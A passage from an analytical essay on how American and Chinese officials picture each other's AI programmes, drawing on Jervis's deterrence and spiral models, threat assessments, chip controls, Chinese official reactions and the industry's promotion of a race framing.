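*Images and policy preferences* (1997) describes a separate experiment in which subjects took part in a simulated international conflict. The experimenter varied whether subjects saw their past relationship with the opponent as friendly or hostile, and how different its culture seemed. Subjects with a hostile relationship developed more negative attitudes and chose more confrontational policies. Because the experimenter created the images, this is better evidence that hostile images cause hostile policies than a survey, which can only show that the two occur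 together.

The way politicians describe an adversary also affects public opinion. *The Cost of Dehumanization* (Ghosn and Bayram, 2025) reports a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of Americans, who were more likely to oppose cooperating with an adversary, even on security, after politicians had described it in dehumanising terms. The effect was greater when the politicians were Republicans. Politicians often drop such language when they need an adversary's help, but by then they may have made it harder to win public support for cooperation.

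None of these experiments tested officials, who have staff and classified briefings and must answer for their mistakes. Tetlock (1998), in *Social Psychology and World Politics*, warned that findings that look solid in a laboratory may disappear inside institutions. Tetlock described a plausible case for treating governments as roughly rational, since they screen out erratic decision-makers and check the rest. Tetlock also suspected that psychologists enjoy finding blunders, but on balance thought the evidence for error and bias was stronger.

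### Deterrence and spiral

Two officials who agree that China is a rival can still have opposite expectations of how it will react to pressure. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis called these expectations the deterrence model and the spiral model.

In the deterrence model, the rival is greedy and shares few interests with the defender. It knows the defender is not threatening it, so it sees a concession as weakness, and a retreat on one issue invites a challenge on another. (Deterrence theory in general need not assume any of this.) In the spiral model, the rival mainly wants security. It takes threats as evidence of hostile plans and arms itself in response, while a concession may calm it.

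According to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, both models explain how mistakes lead to war. In each, a government adopts a policy in the false belief that it will make the rival comply. In the deterrence model, the mistake is offering rewards to an aggressor, while in the spiral model it is threatening or punishing a frightened state. Sometimes either approach would work and sometimes neither would, but often one works and the other makes matters worse, so the choice of model matters.

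An official who holds the deterrence model, for example, expects Beijing to accept any loosening of American chip controls without giving anything in return, and then to ask for more. An official who holds the spiral model expects each new control to convince Beijing that it must build its own chips faster.

Events rarely settle the argument, because both camps can explain whatever happens. Tetlock's example is the end of the Cold War. When Mikhail Gorbachev turned conciliatory in the 1980s, conservatives credited American firmness, and liberals said that Soviet communism had failed from within. If the Soviet Union had returned to Stalinism instead, conservatives would have said that it had shown its true nature, and liberals that hardliners in one country produce hardliners in the other. Each camp will likewise feel vindicated whether China responds to the November 2026 chip rule with new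 limits on minerals or does nothing.

Tetlock argues that beliefs of this kind survive because they are useful. Officials use them to judge what other states want and what would have happened under a different policy, neither of which anyone can observe. But they also make officials prone to certain errors, such as the tendency in the folk picture to explain a rival's conduct by its character.

Tetlock, however, hesitates to call this habit an error, because whether it is one depends on which mistake would do more harm. Suppose an official puts the probability that China is racing to AGI at *p*, the harm from ignoring a real race at *M*, and the harm from responding to an imaginary one at *F*. Treating China as a racer then makes sense when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If ignoring a real race would be nine times as harmful as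 responding to an imaginary one, any probability above 10% is enough. An official who thinks China is probably not racing can therefore still reasonably want to act as if it were.

This calculation's weakness is that it treats *p* as fixed. If the spiral model is right, an American sprint could itself raise *p*, and *F* would have to include the harm from the resulting race.

### Three images of China's AI programme

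Officials' statements about Chinese AI suggest three images, which are again ideal types. No survey shows how many officials hold each one, and a single speech can contain more than one, but the images lead to different predictions.

| Image | Who decides | Main aim | What should be visible if it is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-directed race | Beijing | AGI before the United States | State money and chips concentrated in a few huge training projects |
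| Fast follower | Beijing sets the direction; companies and local governments follow | AI throughout the economy | Targets for the use of AI, and tolerance of a lag at the frontier |
| Competing firms | Founders and investors | Profit, prestige and, for some, AGI | Price wars, differing strategies, and friction with officials |

The most alarmed image, of China running a state-directed AI race, lay behind a congressional commission's 2024 call for an American Manhattan Project. Few officials spell it out in full. Vice President JD Vance came close in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, when he worried that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." In June 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee,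 and Senator Jim Banks were concerned about China eroding America's lead. The headline's comic-book terms summarise the enemy image fairly, but fear of losing a lead does not by itself imply a belief that Beijing is sprinting towards AGI.

Trump's language is harder to classify. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that America opposed "anything to control and stifle SI", meaning superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. He has warned that international rules could hold America back in its race with China (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). But a president can oppose regulation for many reasons, and this speech was more about rules than about Beijing's intentions.

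The word "race" can refer to different contests. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race for "global dominance". The winner is the country with the largest AI ecosystem, with other countries building on its chips, models and standards. A country could win this race without building AGI. Such a race more closely fits the image of China as a fast follower that wants to sell AI to the world.

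American officials tend to picture competing Chinese firms mostly when one of them does something surprising. On 27 January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shaken American stock markets, Trump described it as a business rival, calling its new model "a wake-up call for our industries". By June 2025, an unnamed senior State Department official was telling Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services, which in this account made it an arm of the state. Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot in July 2026 fits either view, since a company can copy an American model for its own profit or for Beijing's benefit.

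### The 2026 threat assessment

The U.S. Intelligence Community's (2026) Annual Threat Assessment, published in March, is the most authoritative public statement of how American officials see China's AI programme. It gives the intelligence agencies' combined view of threats, focusing on the coming year. The agencies call China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and write that it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". They add that China is "driving AI adoption at scale" at home and abroad, using its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships.

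Neither the section on AI nor the overview of China mentions AGI or superintelligence. They describe a determined, state-backed competitor whose visible strength is adoption, which mostly fits the image of a fast follower. The agencies may still see a race to AGI, since this is a short public document and they may be more specific in classified ones.

In 2025, the agencies wrote that China "almost certainly" had a "multifaceted, national-level strategy" to become the most influential AI power by 2030, according to Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*. In 2026, they left the strategy out of the sentence about that goal, but they also dropped "almost certainly" and stated the goal as a fact. The new wording alone does not show that the agencies changed their view.

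Both of Jervis's models appear in the 2026 text. The agencies write that America's lead in AI and chip design is driving other powers to build their own AI industries, which fits the spiral model's explanation of Chinese competition. They use the term "security dilemma" when discussing space weapons. Elsewhere they write that Chinese leaders reduce tension with Washington when it benefits them, partly to "buy time to strengthen" China's position. An official with a bad-faith model of China could quote that sentence to dismiss almost any Chinese concession. But the agencies also report that Beijing wants a stable economic relationship.

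Readers can interpret such a document selectively. A review in The National Interest (2026) praised the document's focus on an "Axis of Aggressors" made up of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, although the agencies had written that the idea of "adversary alignment" overstates how deeply those four countries cooperate. The review also criticised the document for hedging on the most pressing threats, including a crisis over Taiwan.

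### What Beijing plans and pays for

The date 2030 comes from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in July 2017. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some areas by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation centre" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time). The Chinese word for "primary", *zhuyao*, can also mean "major", and Chinese has no articles, so "a major centre" is a possible translation. But the plan also says that Chinese AI should be world-leading overall by 2030, so the American agencies have good grounds for their reading, although the plan doesn't use the word "displace".

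A plan is evidence of what a government wants, but little evidence of what it has achieved. Qian argues that Americans often confuse the two when they cite China's central policy documents. The 2017 plan also predates ChatGPT by five years, so it is a poor guide to what Beijing thinks about AGI now.

The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 calls for the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but sets no target for AGI. The plan fits the image of China as a fast follower very well, and it is the strongest single piece of evidence against the idea that Beijing has organised the whole country for a sprint to AGI. It doesn't rule out a smaller AGI project alongside the public plan, and the Politburo, the Communist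 Party's top leadership body, did call for attention to AGI in April 2023.

A secret sprint would need enormous numbers of chips, and recorded spending doesn't suggest that China is running one. In January 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026), a market commentator's survey, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American cloud companies would spend $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, against about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Private investment in AI companies in 2025 was more than 23 times higher in the United States than in China.

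These figures leave out a lot of Chinese state support. Heffernan notes that government-backed "guidance funds" complicate the comparison of private investment. Local governments also help companies with cheap power, land and computing. The state has put far more money into chips than into models, including 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) for a semiconductor fund in May 2024. An alarmed official could reasonably say that Beijing is developing chips first because models depend on them. If so, the danger lies some years ahead, when Chinese chips are good enough.

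### What Chinese companies want

Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek with money from a hedge fund, gave AGI as its aim in a 2024 interview and complained that the company was held back by a shortage of advanced chips, not of money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further and named artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Alarmed American officials are therefore partly right that China is racing to AGI, but the most visible entrants are businesses that also compete with one another.

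The importance of the distinction between private AI companies and a state project is disputed. If DeepSeek built AGI, the Communist Party could demand access to it, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. Private ownership therefore does little to reassure officials who worry about who would control AGI. The distinction matters more to officials trying to predict what Chinese laboratories will do next, because a company short of chips and money behaves differently from a state project with priority access to both.

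The state does give these companies orders, and some have slowed them down. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after trying to train it on Huawei chips, as the authorities had encouraged it to do. A month later the newspaper reported that China's internet regulator had told the biggest technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Beijing seems to have put self-reliance ahead of speed, since a government that cared above all about reaching AGI first would hardly turn away useful chips. The order also fits poorly with the image of independent firms, which would presumably have preferred to keep buying the chips.

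Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that constraints on the industry, such as shortages, and Beijing's priorities have together led Chinese developers to compete on things other than building the most advanced models. According to Heffernan, the result is cheap, open-weight models that are often among the most used on OpenRouter, where developers choose between rival models, even when the Chinese ones score slightly lower on tests. This is good evidence for the threat assessment's claim that China is spreading AI abroad.

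The agencies' list of China's advantages is more questionable. It includes a "sizeable talent pool" and "extensive datasets", but Qian doubts that either helps much at the frontier. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. Leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do.

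Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, and companies such as Tencent keep outsiders from collecting what people write on their platforms. Developers in both countries therefore train largely on the same Western internet. They also now depend less on raw text. Qian cites an estimate that post-training, in which developers refine a model with specialised data and practice tasks, will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing by late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024. Chinese companies still buy much of this specialised data.

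Qian and the agencies may both be right, because they are discussing different contests. The agencies list talent and data as aids to adoption, and a factory automating its inspections needs ordinary engineers and its own records more than it needs the world's best researchers. An advantage in adoption is not a sign that China is about to overtake America at the frontier.

Distillation also suggests that China is following America. Heffernan cites an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which estimated that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in training compute should give it a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about six and a half months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation. China denies the charge, and the estimate depends on how well an index of capability measures progress. If the estimate is roughly correct, distillation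 keeps Chinese companies close behind American ones but cannot put them ahead, because they can only copy models that somebody else has already built.

### Military use

American officials' alarm is better supported when it concerns China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Dawn reported that, in the 2025 assessment, the American agencies judged that the PLA probably planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people online and support networks for cyberattacks. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies won many of the contracts, but so did universities and smaller private firms. American officials are therefore right that civilian and military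 AI in China are hard to separate.

The line between commercial and military AI is thin in the United States as well as in China, since the Pentagon buys AI from commercial developers. The Chinese military's purchases of AI for surveillance, drones and propaganda would look much the same whether or not Beijing was racing to AGI. Military use shows that Chinese AI can hurt American forces, which is reason enough for some export controls, but it is not evidence for any one of the three images of China's AI programme over the others.

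Espionage is more suggestive because it may involve the state directly. In November 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported on an alleged Chinese espionage campaign against the head of Nvidia. The campaign was reportedly linked to a Singaporean firm that American authorities accuse of helping to divert restricted chips to China. If the allegation is true, Chinese agents were willing to take large risks to target the head of the company whose chips China most needs. A state might do that for an AGI project, but it might equally do so for its weapons designers or cloud industry.

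The best argument for the alarmed image may be that Beijing could change course quickly. It already tells companies which chips to buy, and it could order them to pool their computers and researchers. American officials would then look for indirect signs, such as a leading laboratory that stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on nuclear fission had vanished from Western journals, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. He was right, but companies also withhold research to protect trade secrets, and several American AI laboratories have published less about their methods as competition has grown.

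## How Chinese officials picture America's AI programme

Chinese officials also have to judge a rival's laboratories from outside, but they have more to read than American officials do. American companies publish long accounts of what their models can do, and American politicians argue about AI in public. It is harder to learn what Chinese officials think of this material, because the Communist Party controls most of what they and their experts can publish.

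Chinese officials' basic suspicion of the United States is older than the AI competition. In *Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust* (2012), the Beijing scholar Wang Jisi described a strong belief in China that America's ultimate goal was to preserve its dominance, and that it would therefore try to hold China back. In March 2023, five months after Washington restricted China's access to advanced chips, Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of containing, encircling and suppressing China.

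### Xi and his security minister

Xi was more diplomatic when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026) describes the speech as his most extensive statement on AI to date. In *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), he called AI a "rare, historic opportunity", named the United States as its birthplace, and made no explicit accusation against the country. But he urged countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026) took as veiled criticism of American chip controls.

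Xi was speaking to foreign delegates, many from developing countries, and offered those countries 5,000 training places. The speech is therefore good evidence of how Beijing wants others to see America, but weaker evidence of how Xi himself sees it.

On 13 September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article for a domestic audience in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the country's internet regulator. He described AI as "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" (translated by Cowhig in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). He then listed six risks: to political security, cybersecurity, secrets, balanced technological development, social governance and the military balance.

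America appears in several of the six AI risks listed by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security. According to 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), Chen cited two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that cyberattacks were becoming automated. Under technological development, he accused "relevant countries" of using blacklists, export controls and closed models to hold others back in the name of national security. Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* reported that he also pointed to the American and Israeli war with Iran, where he thought AI had gone from a supporting role to a key one.

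Chen therefore pictures America as a country that already uses AI to spy, attack and fight. His list does not include the loss of human control over AI, which worries many American researchers. Other Chinese officials take that risk seriously. In 2025 the internet regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence and compete with humanity for control.

Outside analysts disagree about how much to read into the article. Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă* reports that Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, saw it as a red line set ahead of safety talks that Beijing was approaching as an adversary. *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* (Dima, 2026) reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings thought it reflected a broader view that China should move faster to use AI to find software flaws and defend itself. Chen runs an intelligence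 agency, so he also has a professional reason to stress foreign threats.

### Reactions to the American calls for a slowdown

The day before Chen's article appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down. According to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), Chen did not mention the essay, and there is no sign that anyone coordinated the timing. Other Chinese institutions did respond to Amodei, though not all in the same way.

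Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, complained on 14 September of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". He was milder a day later, noting the remarks from the American industry and calling for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

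The commerce ministry was harsher. The Global Times, a tabloid owned by the party's *People's Daily*, quoted it as saying that Amodei's essay was more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony". Stan (2026) observed in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as White House policy.

The Global Times went further, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. The Wall Street Journal attributed this idea to the foreign ministry, but Xinhua's short report of Monday's briefing doesn't contain it, and NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* credits the Global Times. According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), the editorial claimed that Amodei had a hidden agenda of three measures against China: banning sales of chips and chipmaking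 equipment, acting against distillation, and protecting model weights from theft.

The newspaper was right that Amodei wanted to restrict China. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips, and he wanted any slowdown to preserve the American lead. But he wrote this openly, so it was not a hidden agenda.

Chinese experts quoted in the same newspaper, the Global Times, offered other explanations. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Xin Qiang of Fudan University said Americans fear that China will catch up faster if they slow down or regulate, and that this fear pushes safety aside. Xin's explanation is close to Jervis's spiral model, so it leaves room for reassurance. The commerce ministry's explanation leaves much less, because a state that seeks hegemony will not stop when it feels safe.

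### What experts and military writers add

Academic writing is calmer but starts from similar premises. 杨, 张 and 李 (2024) argue in a journal article, *大国博弈背景下人工智能对全球产业链安全的影响与治理*, that great-power rivalry has led to a monopoly on computing power and to blocked markets. In *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, Lu and Cai (2025) describe American AI policy under Trump as driven by national security, stripped of ethical concerns and increasingly reliant on sanctions, but they still see considerable room for cooperation on safety, standards and limiting the spread of intelligent weapons. 肖, 孙 and colleagues (2026) also see considerable room for such cooperation in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a set of essays by Tsinghua experts that drew on 14 rounds of unofficial talks with Brookings since 2019.

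Chinese military sources contain less about American motives. In its 2019 defence white paper, China accused the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority" through innovation. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania found that writers in the People's Liberation Army had closely studied the Pentagon's plans for new technology. They worried about falling further behind but hoped that AI would let China overtake the United States. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that defence experts listed technical problems that might keep China from making full use of military AI. Both studies mainly cover what AI can do in war, so they reveal little about what Chinese officers think America wants. They also predate the models that alarmed Chen.

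No published survey seems to have asked Chinese officials what they think American AI is for. *How China Sees the World* (2019), by Huiyun Feng, Kai He and Xiaojun Li, reported surveys of Chinese international relations scholars from 2014 to 2017, before US export controls on AI chips. Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) drew on meetings with Chinese diplomats, military researchers and executives, but all of them were willing to meet an American analyst.

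*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) is the most detailed recent account of how Chinese experts interpret American motives. It argues that political analysts in Beijing search company accounts and opinion polls for evidence of a coordinated plot against China, and tend to miss how sincerely Americans believe what they say and how much they quarrel with each other. When Zhang told a Chinese conference-goer that Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI because he thinks democracy is better, the man found this almost too simple to be true. The article is commentary based on reading and conversation, with no systematic sample.

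### How censorship and propaganda distort the evidence

A 2013 study of Chinese social media by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors let through a good deal of criticism of the government and concentrated on posts that might lead people to act together. But writers also censor themselves. Zhang quotes a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, who began to describe a communist future with AI and then broke off, worried that the post would not get past the censors. The post, which also compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first, was still online five days later.

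If it is safer to criticise American companies than to comment on Chinese politics, outsiders will read a disproportionate number of hostile remarks about those companies. Agreement among Chinese authors is also weak evidence, because those who disagree may keep quiet.

Surveying officials directly would not solve the problem. In experiments published in 2024 by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, over 90% of respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly. When respondents reported only how many statements on a list they agreed with, and not which ones, estimated support fell to between 50% and 70%. Officials have more to lose than ordinary citizens, so they would presumably be at least as careful.

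Propaganda adds a different problem, because the government adjusts its message to the audience. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarises Chen's article in English but leaves out the names of the American models and the war with Iran. The editors may have been saving space, but foreign readers would get a less pointed version than Chinese officials did. Instructions to officials are usually better evidence of belief than speeches to foreigners, because the government needs its own staff to understand the threat. Orders that require a sacrifice are even better evidence.

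### Containment and opportunity

Two images recur in these sources. In the containment image, America restricts chips and other technology to stop China's rise and uses national security as a pretext. In the opportunity image, AI is a new field in which a late starter can catch up or even overtake. Chen used both when he complained of American restrictions and quoted Xi on "leapfrog advances" in science and technology.

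A Chinese official who thinks America is trying to contain China will want China to make its own chips and software, because America can cut off anything it sells to China. The official will also want ways to retaliate, and will distrust American safety proposals because, on this view, accepting limits on AI would lock in America's lead. In its strongest form, this belief is a bad-faith model, in which the official sees even an American offer to slow down as a trick.

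The opportunity image is more about AI than about America. It supports spending on research, using AI widely across the economy, and releasing open-source models that attract foreign users. It can also support good relations with Washington, since a country that is catching up benefits from foreign chips and a few years without conflict. The opportunity and containment images lead to different choices when Nvidia offers China a chip. An official who sees an opportunity would buy it to train better models now, but one who sees containment would refuse it so that Chinese chipmakers have customers. Beijing's reported order in 2025 to stop buying one such chip fits the containment image better.

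Both images, however, discourage slowing down. A country that believes it is behind, and that its rival wants to keep it there, has little reason to pause first. Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the Wall Street Journal that an existential threat from AI looked distant because the technology was still immature. The newspaper also reported that Beijing reacted with alarm when Anthropic released Mythos, which can find security flaws automatically, and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August the Chinese company Z.AI said it had matched Mythos. Its co-founder, Tang Jie, had told employees in July that the company would work on AI that can improve itself, while also investing heavily in safety.

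An American company's product had prompted this effort, but an American official who heard only about Z.AI's result could easily take it as proof that China was racing all along.

### A blacklist rule and its consequences

A dispute in autumn 2025 shows such misreadings on both sides more clearly, because it began with an American government measure. On 29 September the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklists, which include many Chinese technology companies. The stated purpose was to close a loophole that let a listed firm keep buying American technology through a subsidiary.

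China's commerce ministry called the rule a typical case of America overstretching national security and abusing export controls, the same complaint Xi would make in Shanghai the following July. On 9 October the ministry, citing national security, announced its own controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. Foreign companies would need a licence to export some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The ministry would decide case by case on licences for uses in advanced chips, and in AI research with potential military applications.

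The next day Trump called the controls "sinister and hostile", wrote that China had obviously devised the plan years ago, and threatened an additional 100% tariff. The Chinese ministry replied that Washington had introduced a series of new restrictions in the weeks since trade talks in Madrid. At the end of October Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and the two governments agreed to suspend both sets of measures for a year.

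Each government presented its own step as a reasonable precaution and the other's as part of a long-standing plan. Trump had a point, because China had passed an export control law in 2020 and could hardly have drafted such elaborate rules in ten days. But the American rule may well explain the timing of Beijing's move, so the Chinese ministry had a point too.

The sequence is weaker evidence that these images caused the escalation. Even with no particular image of America, the Chinese government might have wanted something to trade away before Trump met Xi, and the two sides did make a swap. A historian would need the ministry's internal arguments from those ten days to separate the two explanations.

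### Mirror images

In 1960 the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner travelled around the Soviet Union and talked to people in Russian. They saw America much as Americans saw the Soviet Union, as a country whose government was aggressive, exploited its people and could not be trusted. Bronfenbrenner called this a mirror image. American and Chinese officials' pictures of each other's AI programmes partly match.

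| Belief about the rival | American version | Chinese version | Do they mirror each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants to dominate | China "aims to displace the U.S." as the leader in AI | America seeks "technological hegemony" | Yes |
| Its companies serve the state | DeepSeek helps China's military | Amodei's essay reveals American policy | Yes |
| Its friendly gestures are tactical | Beijing eases tension partly to "buy time" | The call for a slowdown is a trap | Yes |
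| Its AI products are risky to use | The administration reportedly pushed to shut out Chinese open-weight models (Sinica) | The industry ministry warned of security risks in Anthropic's Claude Code (Dima) | Largely |
| It competes unfairly | China copies American models | America withholds chips | No, but the charges fit together |
| It threatens the political system | A lesser theme in talk about AI | Hostile forces could use AI to undermine party rule | No |

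The American charge of copying and the Chinese charge of withholding reinforce each other. Washington tightens controls because it believes Chinese companies steal, and Beijing takes the controls as further evidence of containment. But American officials fear losing a lead, while Chinese officials fear being kept behind, so the opportunity image has no exact American counterpart.

Political security is an even bigger difference. Chen put it first among his six risks, and he worried about fake videos, machine-written rumours and automated accounts that could turn people against the party. An American promise not to build superintelligence would not address these threats.

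The American and Chinese images of each other can be alike and both be partly accurate. The United States restricts China's access to chips, and Trump says openly that he wants to stay ahead of China. China plans to lead the world in AI by 2030. It is still disputed whether American officials want to limit particular military and AI capabilities or to stop China's economic rise.

Each side is probably most wrong about how united the other is. Jervis observed in 1976 that governments tend to see their rivals as more centralised and better coordinated than they are. American officials do this when they treat a Chinese start-up's model as a move by Beijing, and the Chinese commerce ministry did it when it took Amodei's essay as proof of American policy. Trump had rejected the call to slow down a day before the Global Times carried the ministry's remarks.

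## Where the framings come from: companies, commissions and historical analogies

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that his claim was a sales pitch. Seven years later a congressional commission called for an American AGI Manhattan Project, and one of its members told reporters that China was racing towards AGI.

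American officials based their picture of a racing China partly on Chinese plans and products. Companies, advisory commissions and researchers told them what those plans and products meant, often by comparing them with events of the Second World War or the Cold War. The Altman story, first reported by the *New Yorker*, appears in Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, whose writer also co-wrote *When the Chips are Down* (2026). That paper, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, traces how the technology industry used the idea of a race with China.

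The article traces who made the argument, when, and what they wanted from the government. It draws on testimony to Congress, newspaper advertisements, company submissions, careers and funding, and quotes several China specialists. It concludes that companies used the race narrative to push for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation, and that this narrative rests on a misreading of what Beijing wants. A history of this kind can show that a company warned about China and then won a contract, but not what officials would have believed without the warning. It also leaves out companies that won contracts without mentioning China.

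### How the race argument spread

American alarm about Chinese AI dates from China's AI plan of 2017. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that compared the contest to the space race. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. By 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had noticed that talk of an "AI arms race" was becoming more common. It found that the most vocal proponents came mainly from technology companies and the defence establishment.

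Defence companies had the most obvious motive to promote a rivalry framing, since they stood to gain from military spending on AI. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as America on AI. Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, argued that either America or its adversaries would own the technology. Transformer records a $249 million Pentagon deal for Scale in 2022 and contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

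The argument gained official standing in 2021 with the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. The commissioners warned that without action America would "likely lose its leadership position in AI to China in the next decade". They asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Schmidt later founded a company that develops AI attack drones for Ukraine, according to *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft.

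Companies also took the argument to the public. Meta spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, a group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation", according to Responsible Statecraft. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". That May, a Senate hearing was called "Winning the AI Race", according to the Australian university UTS (2025). A year later, a group backed by technology figures was paying influencers to make videos about the Chinese threat, according to a *WIRED* investigation described in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026).

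### Safety researchers and the chip controls

The race argument also helped people who feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In 2021 and 2022, many of them worried that anyone might misuse the technology. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, this concern then narrowed to China, as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI and might also reach AGI first. The first sweeping American chip controls followed in October 2022.

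Several people behind those controls had worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Jason Matheny, its founding director, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford and had served on Schmidt's commission. Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan later worked on technology in the Biden White House. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the idea spread among such officials that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and would give whoever had it first a decisive lead. On these assumptions, denying China chips was a way both to win and to gain time for safety.

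Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded CSET, the think tank RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses the link. It has therefore paid for some of the research behind the chip controls and for journalism that criticises the story used to justify them.

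AI developers also took this side of the argument. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that a group of democracies scale up AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to chips, an idea he credited to a RAND draft. The same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion dollars of computing and energy infrastructure. He soon started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and is now said to manage over $1.5 billion.

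The Trump administration kept the race framing but defined victory differently. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined it as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Under that definition, selling American chips to China makes sense because Chinese developers will then depend on them. Nvidia, which would sell the chips, agreed. Chip makers lobbied openly for softer controls, and one held a large conference in Washington just before Trump met Xi, according to War on the Rocks. Biden's officials and Trump's drew opposite conclusions about chips from the same framing, so the framing alone cannot explain either policy.

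### Whether interested parties can be right

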